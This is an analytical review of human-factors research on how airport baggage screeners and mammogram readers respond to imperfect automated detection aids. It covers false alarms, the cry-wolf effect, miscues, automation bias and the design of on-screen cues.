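An operator who gives an aid too little weight can dismiss a true alarm or search an item again after the aid has correctly cleared it. Researchers measure responses to alarms and to silence separately, as compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as though a target is present when the aid gives an alarm, and reliance is acting as though none is present when the aid is silent. Meyer drew the distinction in 2001, and Dixon and Wickens used it in 2006 in work on controlling unmanned aircraft. In a screening experiment, compliance is the share of images with an alarm on which the screener answers "threat", and reliance is the share of images without one on which the screener answers "no threat".

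*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe behaviour without implying a psychological cause such as trust. A screener may comply with an alarm because she trusts the detector or because she has recognised the bomb herself.

In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make alarms less informative, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less informative. Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An alarm then multiplies the odds of a target by 17, and silence multiplies them by 0.15. If the false alarm rate rises to 20%, the factor for an alarm drops to 4.3, while the factor for silence rises only to 0.175. If the hit rate falls to 60% instead, the factor for an alarm drops only to 12, but the factor for silence nearly triples, to 0.42. So an operator who weighted alarms and silence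 correctly would react to extra false alarms almost entirely by complying less.

Compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it doesn't) are not entirely separate in practice. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave students a tracking task and a monitoring task, with an imperfect aid for the monitoring. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more. Perhaps false alarms are more noticeable than misses because they interrupt the operator for nothing, and this lowers the operator's opinion of everything the aid does.

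### Half of the true alarms

False alarms are common by design. Designers of safety systems usually take what *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the fail-safe approach, setting the threshold low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. Operators who then get one false alarm after another may respond more slowly, or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. It doesn't appear everywhere. In research on hazard warnings for drivers, some simulator studies found that false alarms reduced compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*

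The main evidence on baggage screening comes from *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), the study behind the CASRA simulation mentioned earlier. In it, 122 professional screeners searched two-view images of cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs (IEDs) and bare explosives, supported by a simulated EDSCB with on-screen alarm resolution. An earlier experiment by Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) had found a large cry-wolf effect for bare explosives with a single-view detector. National aviation authorities, who helped shape the 2020 test, wanted to know whether the effect also occurred with the multi-view machines that most airports had by then.

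The experiment compared three detectors. One had a 21% hit rate and represents a good detector that is active for only a quarter of bags.

| Simulated detector | d' | PPV in the experiment | Compliance with all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% hit rate, 20% false alarm rate | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| 60% hit rate, 5% false alarm rate | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| 21% hit rate, 5% false alarm rate | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

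This choice of detectors separates sensitivity from PPV, and compliance tracked PPV rather than the number of false alarms. The 60%/5% and 21%/5% detectors raised the same number of false alarms, yet screeners complied much less with the 21%/5% detector, because a larger share of its alarms were false. Switching a detector off for most bags therefore spares screeners many false alarms but doesn't make them more likely to believe the remaining ones.

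The screeners hardly needed help with complete bombs. They found 79–88% of them, even with detectors that marked only 60% or 21%. Bare explosives were harder to find, and the screeners were less confident about them. The two detectors with a d' of 1.9 helped greatly with these. But with the 86%/20% detector, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they found far fewer than the detector had marked. The cry-wolf effect took away only part of the aid's benefit.

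Hügli and colleagues prefer d' and PPV to accuracy as measures of reliability, because accuracy would rank the detector with a 21% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate (roughly 88% correct) above the much more helpful one with rates of 86% and 20% (roughly 81% correct).

### Probability matching

The compliance rates in the table are close to the PPVs. Screeners complied with 48% of alarms when 50% were true, and with 28% or 32% when 30% were true. This looks like probability matching, the habit of choosing an answer as often as it is correct. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who matches will predict heads on 70% of tosses and be right 58% of the time. Someone who always predicts heads will be right 70% of the time.

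With alarms, the cost of matching depends on how bad a miss is. Suppose that a detector has alarmed on 100 bags, of which 30 contain an explosive, and that the images give no further clue. Sending on all of them means 70 needless searches and no misses. Sending on none means 30 misses. A screener who matches sends on 30 bags at random and finds 9 explosives, which leaves 21 misses and 21 needless searches. If a miss is C times as bad as a needless search, the costs are

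send on all: 70
send on none: 30 × C
matching: 21 × C + 21

All three are equal when C is about 2.3. Above that, it is best to send on every bag, and below it, it is best to send on none, so matching is never the best rule. In general, the point at which sending on everything becomes worthwhile is

C = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

At 2% prevalence, a detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate has a PPV of 8%, so searching a bag after an alarm is justified only if missing an explosive is more than 11.5 times as bad as a needless search. Almost everyone would rate an explosive on board an aircraft as at least a dozen times as bad.

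It is less clear that the screeners were matching. Compliance is measured across true and false alarms together, so a perfect screener, who accepted every true alarm and dismissed every false one, would comply with 30% of alarms at a PPV of 0.3. Compliance would also rise with the PPV even if false alarms had no effect on the screeners, because a higher PPV means there are more true alarms to accept.

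To estimate the real effect roughly, suppose that screeners accepted one false alarm in ten with either detector, which is close to what later experiments found. Then compliance of 28% at a PPV of 0.3 means that they accepted 70% of the true alarms, and compliance of 48% at a PPV of 0.5 means that they accepted 86%. On these assumptions, the lower PPV led screeners to dismiss 30% of true alarms instead of 14%. But nearly half of those dismissals would have happened at the higher PPV too, which suggests that false alarms are not the only cause.

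### Which alarms screeners dismiss

Screeners in the 2020 experiment accepted true alarms more often than false ones, and they cleared most of the false ones. The 86%/20% detector alarmed on four times as many harmless bags as the other detectors, but the screeners who used it sent about the same share of harmless bags for further inspection as the other screeners did. CASRA describes this as the good side of the cry-wolf effect, because it avoids many needless searches at the checkpoint.

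*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) measured compliance with true and false alarms separately. It is by the same team, though the first author's name is spelled differently. Bombs, guns and knives were hidden in notebooks and other electronic devices, which makes a bomb's components very hard to see. One group of screeners saw each device alone in a tray, and another saw it inside a packed bag. Both groups had a detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. Of its 46 alarms, 12 were true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 26%.

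| Where the device was | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | All alarms accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tray | 58% | 13% | 25% |
| In a bag | 46% | 8% | 18% |

The tray group didn't accept alarms at random, although its overall compliance was almost identical to the PPV. Random matching would have meant accepting 26% of both true and false alarms, but these screeners were more than four times as likely to accept a true alarm as a false one. The bag group had the same PPV but complied less, so the PPV alone doesn't determine compliance. Lack of information is an unlikely explanation in both groups, because the researchers had told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate and let them practise with feedback.

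Huegli and colleagues argue that the bag group complied less because screeners who can't recognise the bomb in the image can't tell that the alarm is true. This seems to be only part of the reason. On images that triggered an alarm, d' was nearly the same in the two groups (1.33 and 1.30), while the alternative measure d_a, with s at 0.6, was moderately lower in the bag group (0.90, compared with 1.06). So the screeners with the harder images may have lost some ability to tell true alarms from false, but they also demanded more evidence before accepting an alarm, even though uncertain operators have good reason to rely more on the aid.

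In the 2020 experiment, the same screeners used the same detector on complete bombs and bare explosives, so the PPV can't explain why they accepted more of its true alarms on complete bombs. With the 86%/20% detector, they found at least 79% of complete bombs. Even if they found every bomb that the detector missed, they must have accepted about three quarters of its true alarms on complete bombs, compared with only half on bare explosives.

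Screeners also dismissed few correct alarms for complete bombs in a later study, where most alarms were correct. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed the decisions of 99 screeners whose detector marked 75% of bombs and was correct in 48 of its 80 alarms. The screeners found 90–93% of the bombs, so by the same reasoning they dismissed at most about 13% of the correct alarms. They also accepted far more correct alarms than incorrect ones.

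Screeners therefore seem to treat a red frame as a reason to look at an object, and then decide mostly by what the object looks like. This works for a bomb with visible wires and a detonator, which they would probably have found without the alarm. They are most likely to dismiss the alarm for a bare explosive, even though the frame is often the only sign of a threat.

### False alarms that look like threats

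If screeners check each alarm against the image, the appearance of false alarms should matter as well as their number. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Some cues are more equal than others* with 120 psychology students, who searched greyscale X-ray images for guns and knives. The aid drew a red frame around a suspicious object and showed the word "Target". For half of the students, its false alarms were plausible and marked objects shaped something like a weapon, such as a suitcase roller support that resembled a gun. For the other half, they were implausible and marked objects that nobody should mistake for a weapon, such as a plastic box. The difference was moderate, with people in a pilot study rating the plausible objects at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the implausible ones at 0.25.

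Plausible false alarms raised compliance from 70% to 79% and lowered sensitivity from a d' of 2.57 to 2.14. (The paper's abstract contradicts its results by giving the opposite direction.) The extra compliance was not an improvement. It probably came from students accepting false alarms they would have dismissed if the marked object had looked less like a weapon.

The study also varied the aid's reliability. When the aid was right 72% of the time instead of 91%, compliance fell from 82% to 67% and reliance from 85% to 77%. But the less reliable aid made both more false alarms and more misses, so this result can't show which kind of error reduced which behaviour.

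Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that improving a detector could make its mistakes harder for screeners to correct, because it might stop marking plastic boxes and make only mistakes that a person could also make. However, their experiment compared equal numbers of false alarms, and a better detector will usually raise fewer. The participants were also novices, and a trained screener may know what a roller support looks like. The researchers recommend training with everyday objects as well as weapons.

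Half of the students also read that the aid sometimes fails because it can confuse a harmless object with a similar-looking prohibited one. This explanation didn't improve detection or change compliance, and it slowed their responses from 1.37 to 1.59 seconds when a target was present. The explanation was short and had no examples, so a longer interactive course might work better.

### Alarms at a working checkpoint

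Threats are much rarer at work than in these experiments, so a smaller share of alarms are correct. About 9% of the images in the 2020 study contained an explosive, and 30% of the alarms from the detector with an 86% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate were correct. At a checkpoint, where the rate of threats is 1–2%, only 4–8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

If compliance keeps falling with the PPV, screeners at work will dismiss more than half of the true alarms on bare explosives. We can't estimate how many more from the experiments, because none of them tested a PPV that low. Working screeners also face real consequences, which could make them more careful than in a simulator, but they have had years of false alarms instead of an hour.

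Prevalence also affects how unreasonable the dismissals are. We can use the criterion formula from the previous section to work out how bad a miss would have to be for the screeners' choices to be right. In the 2022 experiment, where the PPV was 26%, the tray group accepted 58% of true alarms and 13% of false ones. Those rates are right for somebody who thinks a missed bomb is 1.5 times as bad as a needless search. For the group with devices in bags, the figure is 1.1. Nobody in aviation security thinks a miss matters so little. But if one bag in a million held a bomb, the tray group's rates would suit somebody who thinks a miss is about 65,000 times as bad as a search. The calculation is crude because it uses group averages and assumes equally wide curves. Still, it shows that screeners who brought their work habits into the simulator could look reckless there while behaving quite sensibly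 for the bags they normally see.

That defence doesn't help an airport that wants to pass its covert tests, or one that uses the detector because bombs are rare and disastrous. Such airports need to know whether anything can stop screeners from dismissing true alarms.

### Should screeners send on every alarmed bag?

To remedy this, CASRA proposes the instruction mentioned earlier, to send on every alarmed bag where the PPV is below 0.5. It cites laboratory work by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) to support its claim that clear instructions help prevent the cry-wolf effect. For screeners, the rule is still a proposal. The 2020 experiment compared detectors, not instructions, and the later experiments also let screeners judge each alarm themselves.

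We can estimate what the rule would achieve if screeners followed it. The estimate assumes that 20 of 1,000 bags contain a bare explosive, and that screeners who are free to dismiss alarms accept half of the true ones and 13% of the false ones. The last two rows use the 80% hit rate and 5% false alarm rate that Huegli and colleagues give for CT-based detectors.

| Detector | What screeners do with alarms | Explosives found through alarms | Harmless bags searched because of alarms |
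|---|---|---|---|
| 86%/20% | Judge each one | 9 | 25 |
| 86%/20% | Send on every bag | 17 | 196 |
| 80%/5% | Judge each one | 8 | 6 |
| 80%/5% | Send on every bag | 16 | 49 |

Under these assumptions, the instruction doubles the number of explosives found with either detector. Each additional explosive found comes with about 20 needless searches with the older 86%/20% detector, and about five with the CT-based one. Both numbers seem small for finding a bomb, but an airport also needs enough staff to do the searches. With the older detector, staff would have to search 21% of all bags, about four times what the simulations suggest airports can handle without extra staff. So the instruction is least practical for detectors with many false alarms, which are the ones that screeners are most inclined to ignore.

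The threshold of 0.5 is also hard to justify. At 2% prevalence, nearly every detector falls below it, so the condition makes little difference. Searching an alarmed bag also becomes more worthwhile as the PPV rises, which gives no reason to require searches only below 0.5. Presumably, the threshold was chosen because people most need an order when most of the alarms they see are false. But in the 2020 experiment, even when the PPV was 0.5, screeners found fewer bare explosives than the detector had marked. The 2025 paper drops the condition and recommends sending on every alarmed bag.

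Screeners can still disobey an instruction to send a bag on, for example when they have already sent on many packets of cheese that day and passengers are waiting. Automating the decision prevents this. In both arrangements, most bags that reach the search table are harmless, so the staff there could also develop a cry-wolf effect and search less thoroughly, although they have better evidence than an image.

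### What CT-based detectors change

CASRA expects the lower false alarm rates of CT-based detectors to weaken the cry-wolf effect. Lower rates make the instruction much less work to follow, as the table shows, but they may do less for screeners who judge alarms themselves. A detector with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a PPV of 25% at 2% prevalence and 14% at 1% prevalence. Both are below the 30% at which screeners in the 2020 experiment ignored half of the true alarms on bare explosives. Better images could help more than the higher PPV if a three-dimensional view lets screeners recognise an explosive charge that they would have mistaken for food on a flat image.

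The search table may also fill up again as airports add detectors for other items. Huegli and colleagues consider it reasonable to search every bag on which either a CT-based explosives detector or an APIDS alarms, and think this shouldn't require extra staff. CASRA reports that the simulation behind that claim supports searching 5% of bags. Two detectors that each alarm on 5% of harmless bags would together send nearly 10% of them to be searched. To keep the total near 5%, each detector would need a false alarm rate of about 2%.

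## Why do operators miss threats that the aid did not mark?

A screener who accepted every alarm would still have to find the threats that raise none. These are the explosives that the detector misses and, if it detects only explosives, all guns and knives. In some experiments, people found fewer of these unmarked targets when they had an aid. In others, they missed more when the aid had drawn a frame around something harmless in the same image. The usual explanations are automation bias and complacency.

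### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias means giving an aid's advice too much weight relative to one's own examination. It can lead an operator to follow wrong advice, such as by sending a harmless bag for further inspection because the aid drew a frame on its image, or to overlook something the aid did not report. Complacency means checking the aid too little, such as by glancing at an image without a frame instead of searching it.

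Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a joint explanation based on attention. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguished the two by the aid's error, linking incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. By their division, overlooking an unmarked bomb is a sign of complacency, but by the definition above it could also be automation bias.

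To show automation bias, researchers need to compare decisions about the same images with and without the aid. If people miss a knife more often when the aid fails to mark it than when they have no aid, the missing mark has influenced them. Complacency is harder to show because it concerns what people do before they decide. Evidence for it would be shorter inspections or eye movements that skip more of the image, but researchers would also need a standard for how much checking the situation required.

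A missed threat alone does not prove that the aid caused the miss. Misses are common in any difficult search, and *The message matters*, a paper on breast screening, cites estimates that 20–40% of cancers go unnoticed at the first screening. A screener may also check the right place but lack the knowledge to recognise the threat.

Some misses result from using the aid correctly. The ideal operator in the earlier example finds 77% of targets without the aid, but only 34% of those that the detector leaves unmarked. This operator could not do better overall, but someone who looked only at the unmarked targets might call the misses complacency.

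A screener who misses a knife while using an explosives detector can't justify the miss by the lack of an alarm. The detector doesn't respond to knives, so the lack of an alarm is no reason to search for them less carefully.

### From the mark to the miss

Suppose a bag has a block of cheese at one end and a knife at the other, and the explosives detector puts a red frame around the cheese. This is a miscue, an alarm that marks a harmless area while the real target is elsewhere in the same image.

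Screeners look first at the area the aid has framed. In an eye-tracking study by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), people mainly inspected the areas that a computer had marked. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, suggests that radiologists search differently from the outset if the marks are already visible.

She then has to judge the framed object. She looks at its shape and texture in both views, perhaps compares it with other food she has seen, and correctly decides it is cheese. This takes part of the few seconds she has for the bag.

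After rejecting a false alarm, a screener may stop searching the bag too early. Radiologists make a similar mistake when they find one abnormality and miss a second, which researchers call a subsequent search miss. In a review, Adamo and colleagues (2021) found that these misses are more frequent when the second target looks unlike the first, as a knife looks unlike an explosive charge. Moher (2020) found that conspicuous distracting objects can also make people give up a search early. The comparison with radiology is imperfect, because the radiologist has found something real while the screener has only rejected a false alarm. Still, the screener may feel that she has finished with the bag once she has dealt with the alarm.

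An operator who stops after examining one end of a bag may not realise that she has paid little attention to the other end. People remember poorly which areas they have already searched. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and were then no better at marking where they had looked than they would have been by guessing. As its title suggests, simply showing searchers where they have looked doesn't solve the problem.

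The screener in this example never trusted the aid too much. She dismissed its alarm, and was right to, but still missed the knife.

### An experiment with miscued knives

In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues studied whether this happens to professionals. They tested 112 screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed all trials. Each screener judged 534 colour images of cabin bags, shown from two angles; 64 contained a complete bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The screeners had 15 seconds for each image, a limit that many airports also apply, and had to click on the object they considered a threat.

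The simulated explosives detector put a frame around 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also put a frame on 32 of the 470 images without a bomb, a false alarm rate of 7%. The three groups of screeners received the same number of false alarms, but on different images.

| Wrong alarms in the group | On harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
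| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate, and explained that a wrong alarm could appear on a harmless bag or on one with a gun or knife elsewhere in it. They did not say how often each kind of wrong alarm would happen. The screeners then practised on 66 images with feedback.

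Both groups with miscues found significantly fewer knives than the group with only false alarms, with a difference of about 8 percentage points across the groups. Guns, which are larger than knives and vary less in shape, were less affected, and only the group with both kinds of wrong alarm found significantly fewer of them. The small differences in bomb detection could easily be due to chance, and response times were similar in all groups.

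The similar response times don't support the idea that screeners ended their search early, but they don't rule it out. A screener could spend two extra seconds on the cheese and two fewer on the rest of the bag, and the total would stay the same.

### How much harm a miscue does

The difference of 8 points is an average over all 32 knife images. In the group with only miscues, 16 of those images had a miscue, so if the others were unaffected, knife detection on the miscued images must have fallen by about 16 points. In the group with both kinds of error, only eight knife images had a miscue, so the same average difference would require a fall of 32 points on those.

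A miscue did twice as much harm in the mixed group as in the group that saw only miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscue-only group learned what a wrong alarm meant. Every image with a wrong alarm in that group also contained a gun or knife, so a screener who recognised the framed object as harmless had good reason to keep looking. In the mixed group, only half of the images with wrong alarms contained a gun or knife. The explanation is plausible, but each group had only about 33 people, and the two groups with miscues did not differ reliably in how many knives they found. Miscues may also have affected how screeners searched images without a frame.

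At a checkpoint, a wrong alarm is almost no evidence that the bag contains a threat elsewhere. Even with threat image projection, only about 1–2% of images contain a gun, a knife or another non-explosive threat, so nearly all wrong alarms appear on harmless bags. Screeners therefore have less reason to keep searching than participants in the experiment did. Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more harm at checkpoints than in the experiment, because people miss rare targets more often.

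However, miscues would be much less common at work than in the experiments, where the researchers put one on a quarter or a half of the knife images. A detector with a false alarm rate of 7% should wrongly frame something in about 7% of bags with a knife, if it gives false alarms on these bags as often as on others. If detection falls by 16–32 percentage points on those bags, the overall share of knives found falls by about 1–2 points. With an older detector that has a false alarm rate of 20%, it would fall by about 3–6 points.

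Huegli and colleagues call the 8-point difference substantial in terms of security risks. A loss that large would be substantial, but the figure probably overstates the average loss with a modern detector. If a detector has a 7% false alarm rate, miscues could directly cause screeners to miss at most 7% of knives, even if they missed every miscued one. The loss could be larger only if miscues also made screeners worse at searching other bags.

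The experiment also counts as misses some answers that might lead staff to the threat at a real checkpoint. A screener who clicked on the cheese instead of the knife did not score a hit, but at an airport the bag would go to secondary search, where staff could find the knife by hand. The danger arises when a screener correctly dismisses the alarm and returns the bag with the knife still inside. Searching every alarmed bag, as Huegli and colleagues recommend, would prevent this, but only if staff search the whole bag rather than just testing the framed object for explosives.

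### Were these screeners complacent?

Huegli and colleagues argue that the screeners were not complacent. The screeners could tell correct alarms from wrong ones, and those who saw only miscues accepted the fewest wrong alarms. The researchers take this as evidence that screeners actively processed the alarms and adapted to them. They add that nobody can become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

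Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because screeners accepted an alarm by clicking on the framed object. If a bag also contained a gun, a screener who saw it would naturally click on the gun instead, so screeners would accept fewer miscues even if they had not adapted to anything.

The low share of correct alarms also doesn't rule out that operators became complacent when the detector gave no alarm. It gave none on 454 images, and only 16 of those contained a bomb. An operator who assumed that images without an alarm had no bomb would therefore have been right 96% of the time, which might well tempt an operator to stop looking for bombs in them.

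The bomb results are better evidence that the screeners resisted this temptation and searched for bombs themselves. Their overall hit rate was 90–93%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found 60–72% of the 16 bombs that the detector missed, and more if they rejected any correct alarms.

The results also fit distraction by the frame better than complacency. The groups differed in how many knives they found, but hardly at all in how many bombs. Someone who relied too much on an explosives detector should instead miss unmarked explosives and have more attention left for knives.

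The detector may still have affected how carefully the screeners looked for bombs. The experiment had no group without an aid, so we can't tell whether they would have found more of the 16 bombs without it. They also worked in a quiet room with a single task, while Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once. A screener with a queue of passengers and a full belt may be more tempted to rely on the detector.

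### Larger effects among students

Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found a much larger effect when students searched greyscale X-ray images of luggage for knives. According to Huegli and colleagues, the students benefited from correctly placed marks, especially when the aid was reliable, but missed most of the targets when the mark was in the wrong place.

Goh's 2005 dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, examined how well people search after losing the aid. Participants first worked with a green circle around the suspected target, a less specific signal, or no aid. All of them then searched without help. Those who had used an aid did better than those who had not, and the advantage was greatest for people who had worked with the more reliable circle. Eye tracking showed that participants with the circle had spent more time looking at the target,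 which may have helped them learn what targets look like.

A mark can distract people from the rest of an image, but it didn't make these participants worse at searching on their own. The benefit may not extend to experienced screeners, who have less to learn about what knives and guns look like.

### Missed cancers in mammography

The best comparison between people with and without an aid comes from breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women together with the software's output. Half the women had cancer, and the researchers had chosen cases so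 that the output was wrong for half the cancers.

The results were unexpected, so the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the CAD output. On average, the readers with CAD found significantly fewer of the cancers than those without it. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. This looks like automation bias, which Alberdi and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation, although the two groups had different readers.

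This does not show that CAD made these readers worse in their normal work. Suppose the software helps readers find 5 percentage points more of the cancers it marks correctly, but 15 points fewer of the others. If it is wrong about half of the cancers, as in this test, readers will find 5 points fewer overall. If it is wrong about one in ten, they will find 3 points more. The test set was good for revealing harm from wrong output, but it could not measure the net effect of CAD in a clinic. Studies of CAD in clinical use at the time disagreed, with some finding a significant increase in detected cancers and others almost none.

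Averages can also hide that the same software helps with some decisions and harms others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues tried to separate the two in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. A reader may also call a woman with cancer back for more tests because of a harmless spot. This counts as a success even though the reader never noticed the cancer. Similarly, a screener might search a bag because the aid marked a block of cheese, and find a knife.

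Kunar and colleagues (2017) used mammograms in laboratory experiments on rare cancers. Marks in the right place helped people find cancers, but people benefited less when a mark was in the wrong place. Huegli and colleagues say miscues had larger effects in both mammography studies than in their own.

These findings concern old software. According to *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, recent AI systems approach the performance of radiologists in screening mammograms. A better system leaves fewer cancers unmarked, so readers have fewer chances to make this kind of error. But they may be less prepared for the cancers the system does miss, since they will have seen it succeed many more times before it fails. The 2004 results don't show which effect is larger.

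Newer studies don't answer this question just by reporting that readers became more accurate. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that research on AI assistance has often measured accuracy and reading time, but seldom how radiologists search. To answer the question, researchers need to report separately how many abnormalities readers find when the system marks the wrong place or nothing at all, and compare that with how many they find in the same cases without assistance.

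### Why the effects differ

The two baggage experiments differ most obviously in what the aid was designed to detect. The students in Goh's experiment were searching for knives with an aid that detected knives. A misplaced frame therefore drew their attention to a harmless object and also implied that the rest of the image was probably clear. The screeners' aid detected explosives, so it gave them no reason to think that the rest of the bag contained no knife. This difference alone could explain why miscues impaired the students' performance more.

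Expertise probably matters too. Screeners recognize many everyday objects by sight, so they can dismiss a wrong frame quickly and have more time for the rest of the bag. But expertise isn't enough to prevent missed threats. The mammogram readers were professionals and still found fewer cancers with CAD.

Huegli and colleagues also suggest that colour helped their screeners. Baggage scanners show different materials in different colours, which can make a prohibited item stand out even when a red frame draws attention elsewhere. The students and the mammogram readers had only greyscale images. Colour is a plausible explanation, but the experiments also differed in their participants, targets and aids. Researchers could test it by showing the same miscued bags in colour and in greyscale.

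Prevalence is a poor explanation for the gap between the screeners and Alberdi's readers. Targets appeared in 24% of the baggage images and 50% of the mammogram cases, so if rare targets made miscues more harmful, miscues should have harmed the screeners' performance more. Prevalence matters more when applying either result to real work. Cancers typically appear in fewer than 1% of cases, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. A person who expects to find nothing has less reason to search the rest of an image after dealing with a mark.

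How many threats the aid misses, and how hard they are to spot, could also matter. The explosives detector missed a quarter of the bombs, and a trained screener can recognise most complete bombs, so the screeners were often reminded that they had to search for themselves. Chavaillaz and colleagues describe experiments by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid missed either easy or difficult targets. Participants trusted their own abilities more and reported a target more often when it missed easy ones, but trusted the aid more when its misses were harder to notice. People may therefore check an aid least when it misses only the most difficult targets, because they rarely notice its mistakes.

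### What shape detectors may change

Screeners at airports that add software to detect guns and knives (APIDS) will be in a situation closer to that of Goh's students. If the software frames a metal support in a bag but overlooks a knife beside a laptop, the frame distracts the screener, who also has reason to believe that the bag contains no knife because the software normally finds them. The results with an explosives detector may therefore underestimate the harm from miscues, although a good shape detector will also mark most of the knives that screeners would otherwise miss.

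Eye tracking could show how screeners search with such software. CASRA has run an experiment on how APIDS affects screeners' image analysis, including how long they look at threats with and without the software. It plans to share the findings once it has analysed the data. Threats that the software leaves unmarked would be the most informative cases. Screeners who never look at these threats need to search more of the image, while those who look at them and still clear the bag need help recognising them.

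## Does it matter how the advice is shown, graded or ranked?

A detector calculates how strongly each part of an image resembles a threat, and a designer decides how much of that calculation the operator sees. The screen can show a single word or a frame around the suspicious object. The advice can appear before or after the operator judges the image, and it can be a yes or no or have several levels. The software can also sort items by risk before anyone looks at them. These choices can change how much an operator gains from the detector, although they don't change its sensitivity.

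### A warning or a frame

An indirect cue signals only that a target is somewhere in the image, while a direct cue, such as the red frame of an explosives detector, also marks its location.

A calculation shows why it helps to mark the target's location. Suppose a bag holds ten objects and the screener rates how suspicious each one looks. Ratings of harmless objects have a standard deviation of 1, and targets rate 2 units higher on average. Any of the ten objects may look suspicious by chance, so the screener needs a strict criterion of about 2.0 for each object to stop no more than 20% of harmless bags. Only about half of targets exceed it. If the aid frames one object, the screener can use a criterion of 0.84 with the same 20% of false alarms, and 88% of correctly framed targets exceed it. If the aid shows only the word "target", the screener can lower the criterion but must still judge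 all ten objects.

A frame also makes the advice easier to check. A screener who gets only a word and finds nothing can't tell whether the aid was wrong or the target is still hidden in the bag.

*Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) tested direct and indirect cues on 140 participants, who searched X-ray images of cabin luggage for prohibited items. Twenty had no aid. The others had direct cues, indirect cues, or a free choice of direct, indirect or no cues, and the aid's reliability was either low or high. Direct cues had a clear advantage in both detection and speed. Free choice brought no benefit, because participants used it only to select the level of help they preferred.

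In her dissertation, Goh compared a green circle around the suspected target with a green border around the whole image. Participants' reliance on the aid was closer to ideal with the circle. A more reliable aid also helped them much more with the circle, but with the border it was hardly better than a less reliable one. Perhaps people shown the border still had to search the whole image, so their own search limited the result. An airport that bought a better detector but displayed only a general warning might therefore gain little.

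Despite the harm that misplaced marks can do, frames are still the better choice for a detector that usually marks the right object.

### Before or after the operator's own judgement

If a misplaced mark does harm by attracting the eye, one remedy is to hide it until the operator has searched the image. Kunar tested this in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022). She taught students to recognise a cancer on a mammogram, then had them judge 1,000 images in each condition. In 100 of these, she had copied a cancer onto a normal mammogram. The simulated software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 20 images with a cancer, and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images, so about 20% of its marks were correct.

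The first experiment compared marks that appeared with the image and marks that participants could request after giving a first answer. When marks were available only on request, participants missed more cancers (32% versus 26%) but had a lower false alarm rate (17% versus 30%). They requested the marks on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer, which suggests that they didn't know when they needed help.

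In the second experiment, the marks appeared either at once or always after the first answer, as a final check. Participants missed less with the final check (21%) than with immediate marks (29%) or with marks on request in the first experiment (32%), and false alarms did not increase significantly in either comparison. The comparison with marks on request is weaker because the two experiments had different instructions. After many hasty answers in the first, Kunar encouraged participants in the second to take their time. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since misses with immediate marks were no lower in the second experiment than in the first.

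It is less clear why the final check worked. Participants took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only 0.5 seconds over the second, so they can't have searched the image again thoroughly. The improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. Kunar suggests that participants trusted the software to have found something they had missed. But they answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who changed their answer to "present" because of a mark on healthy tissue scored a hit without having seen the cancer. If this happened often, false alarms on healthy images with a mark should have risen too, and they didn't. Kunar also finds the pattern puzzling.

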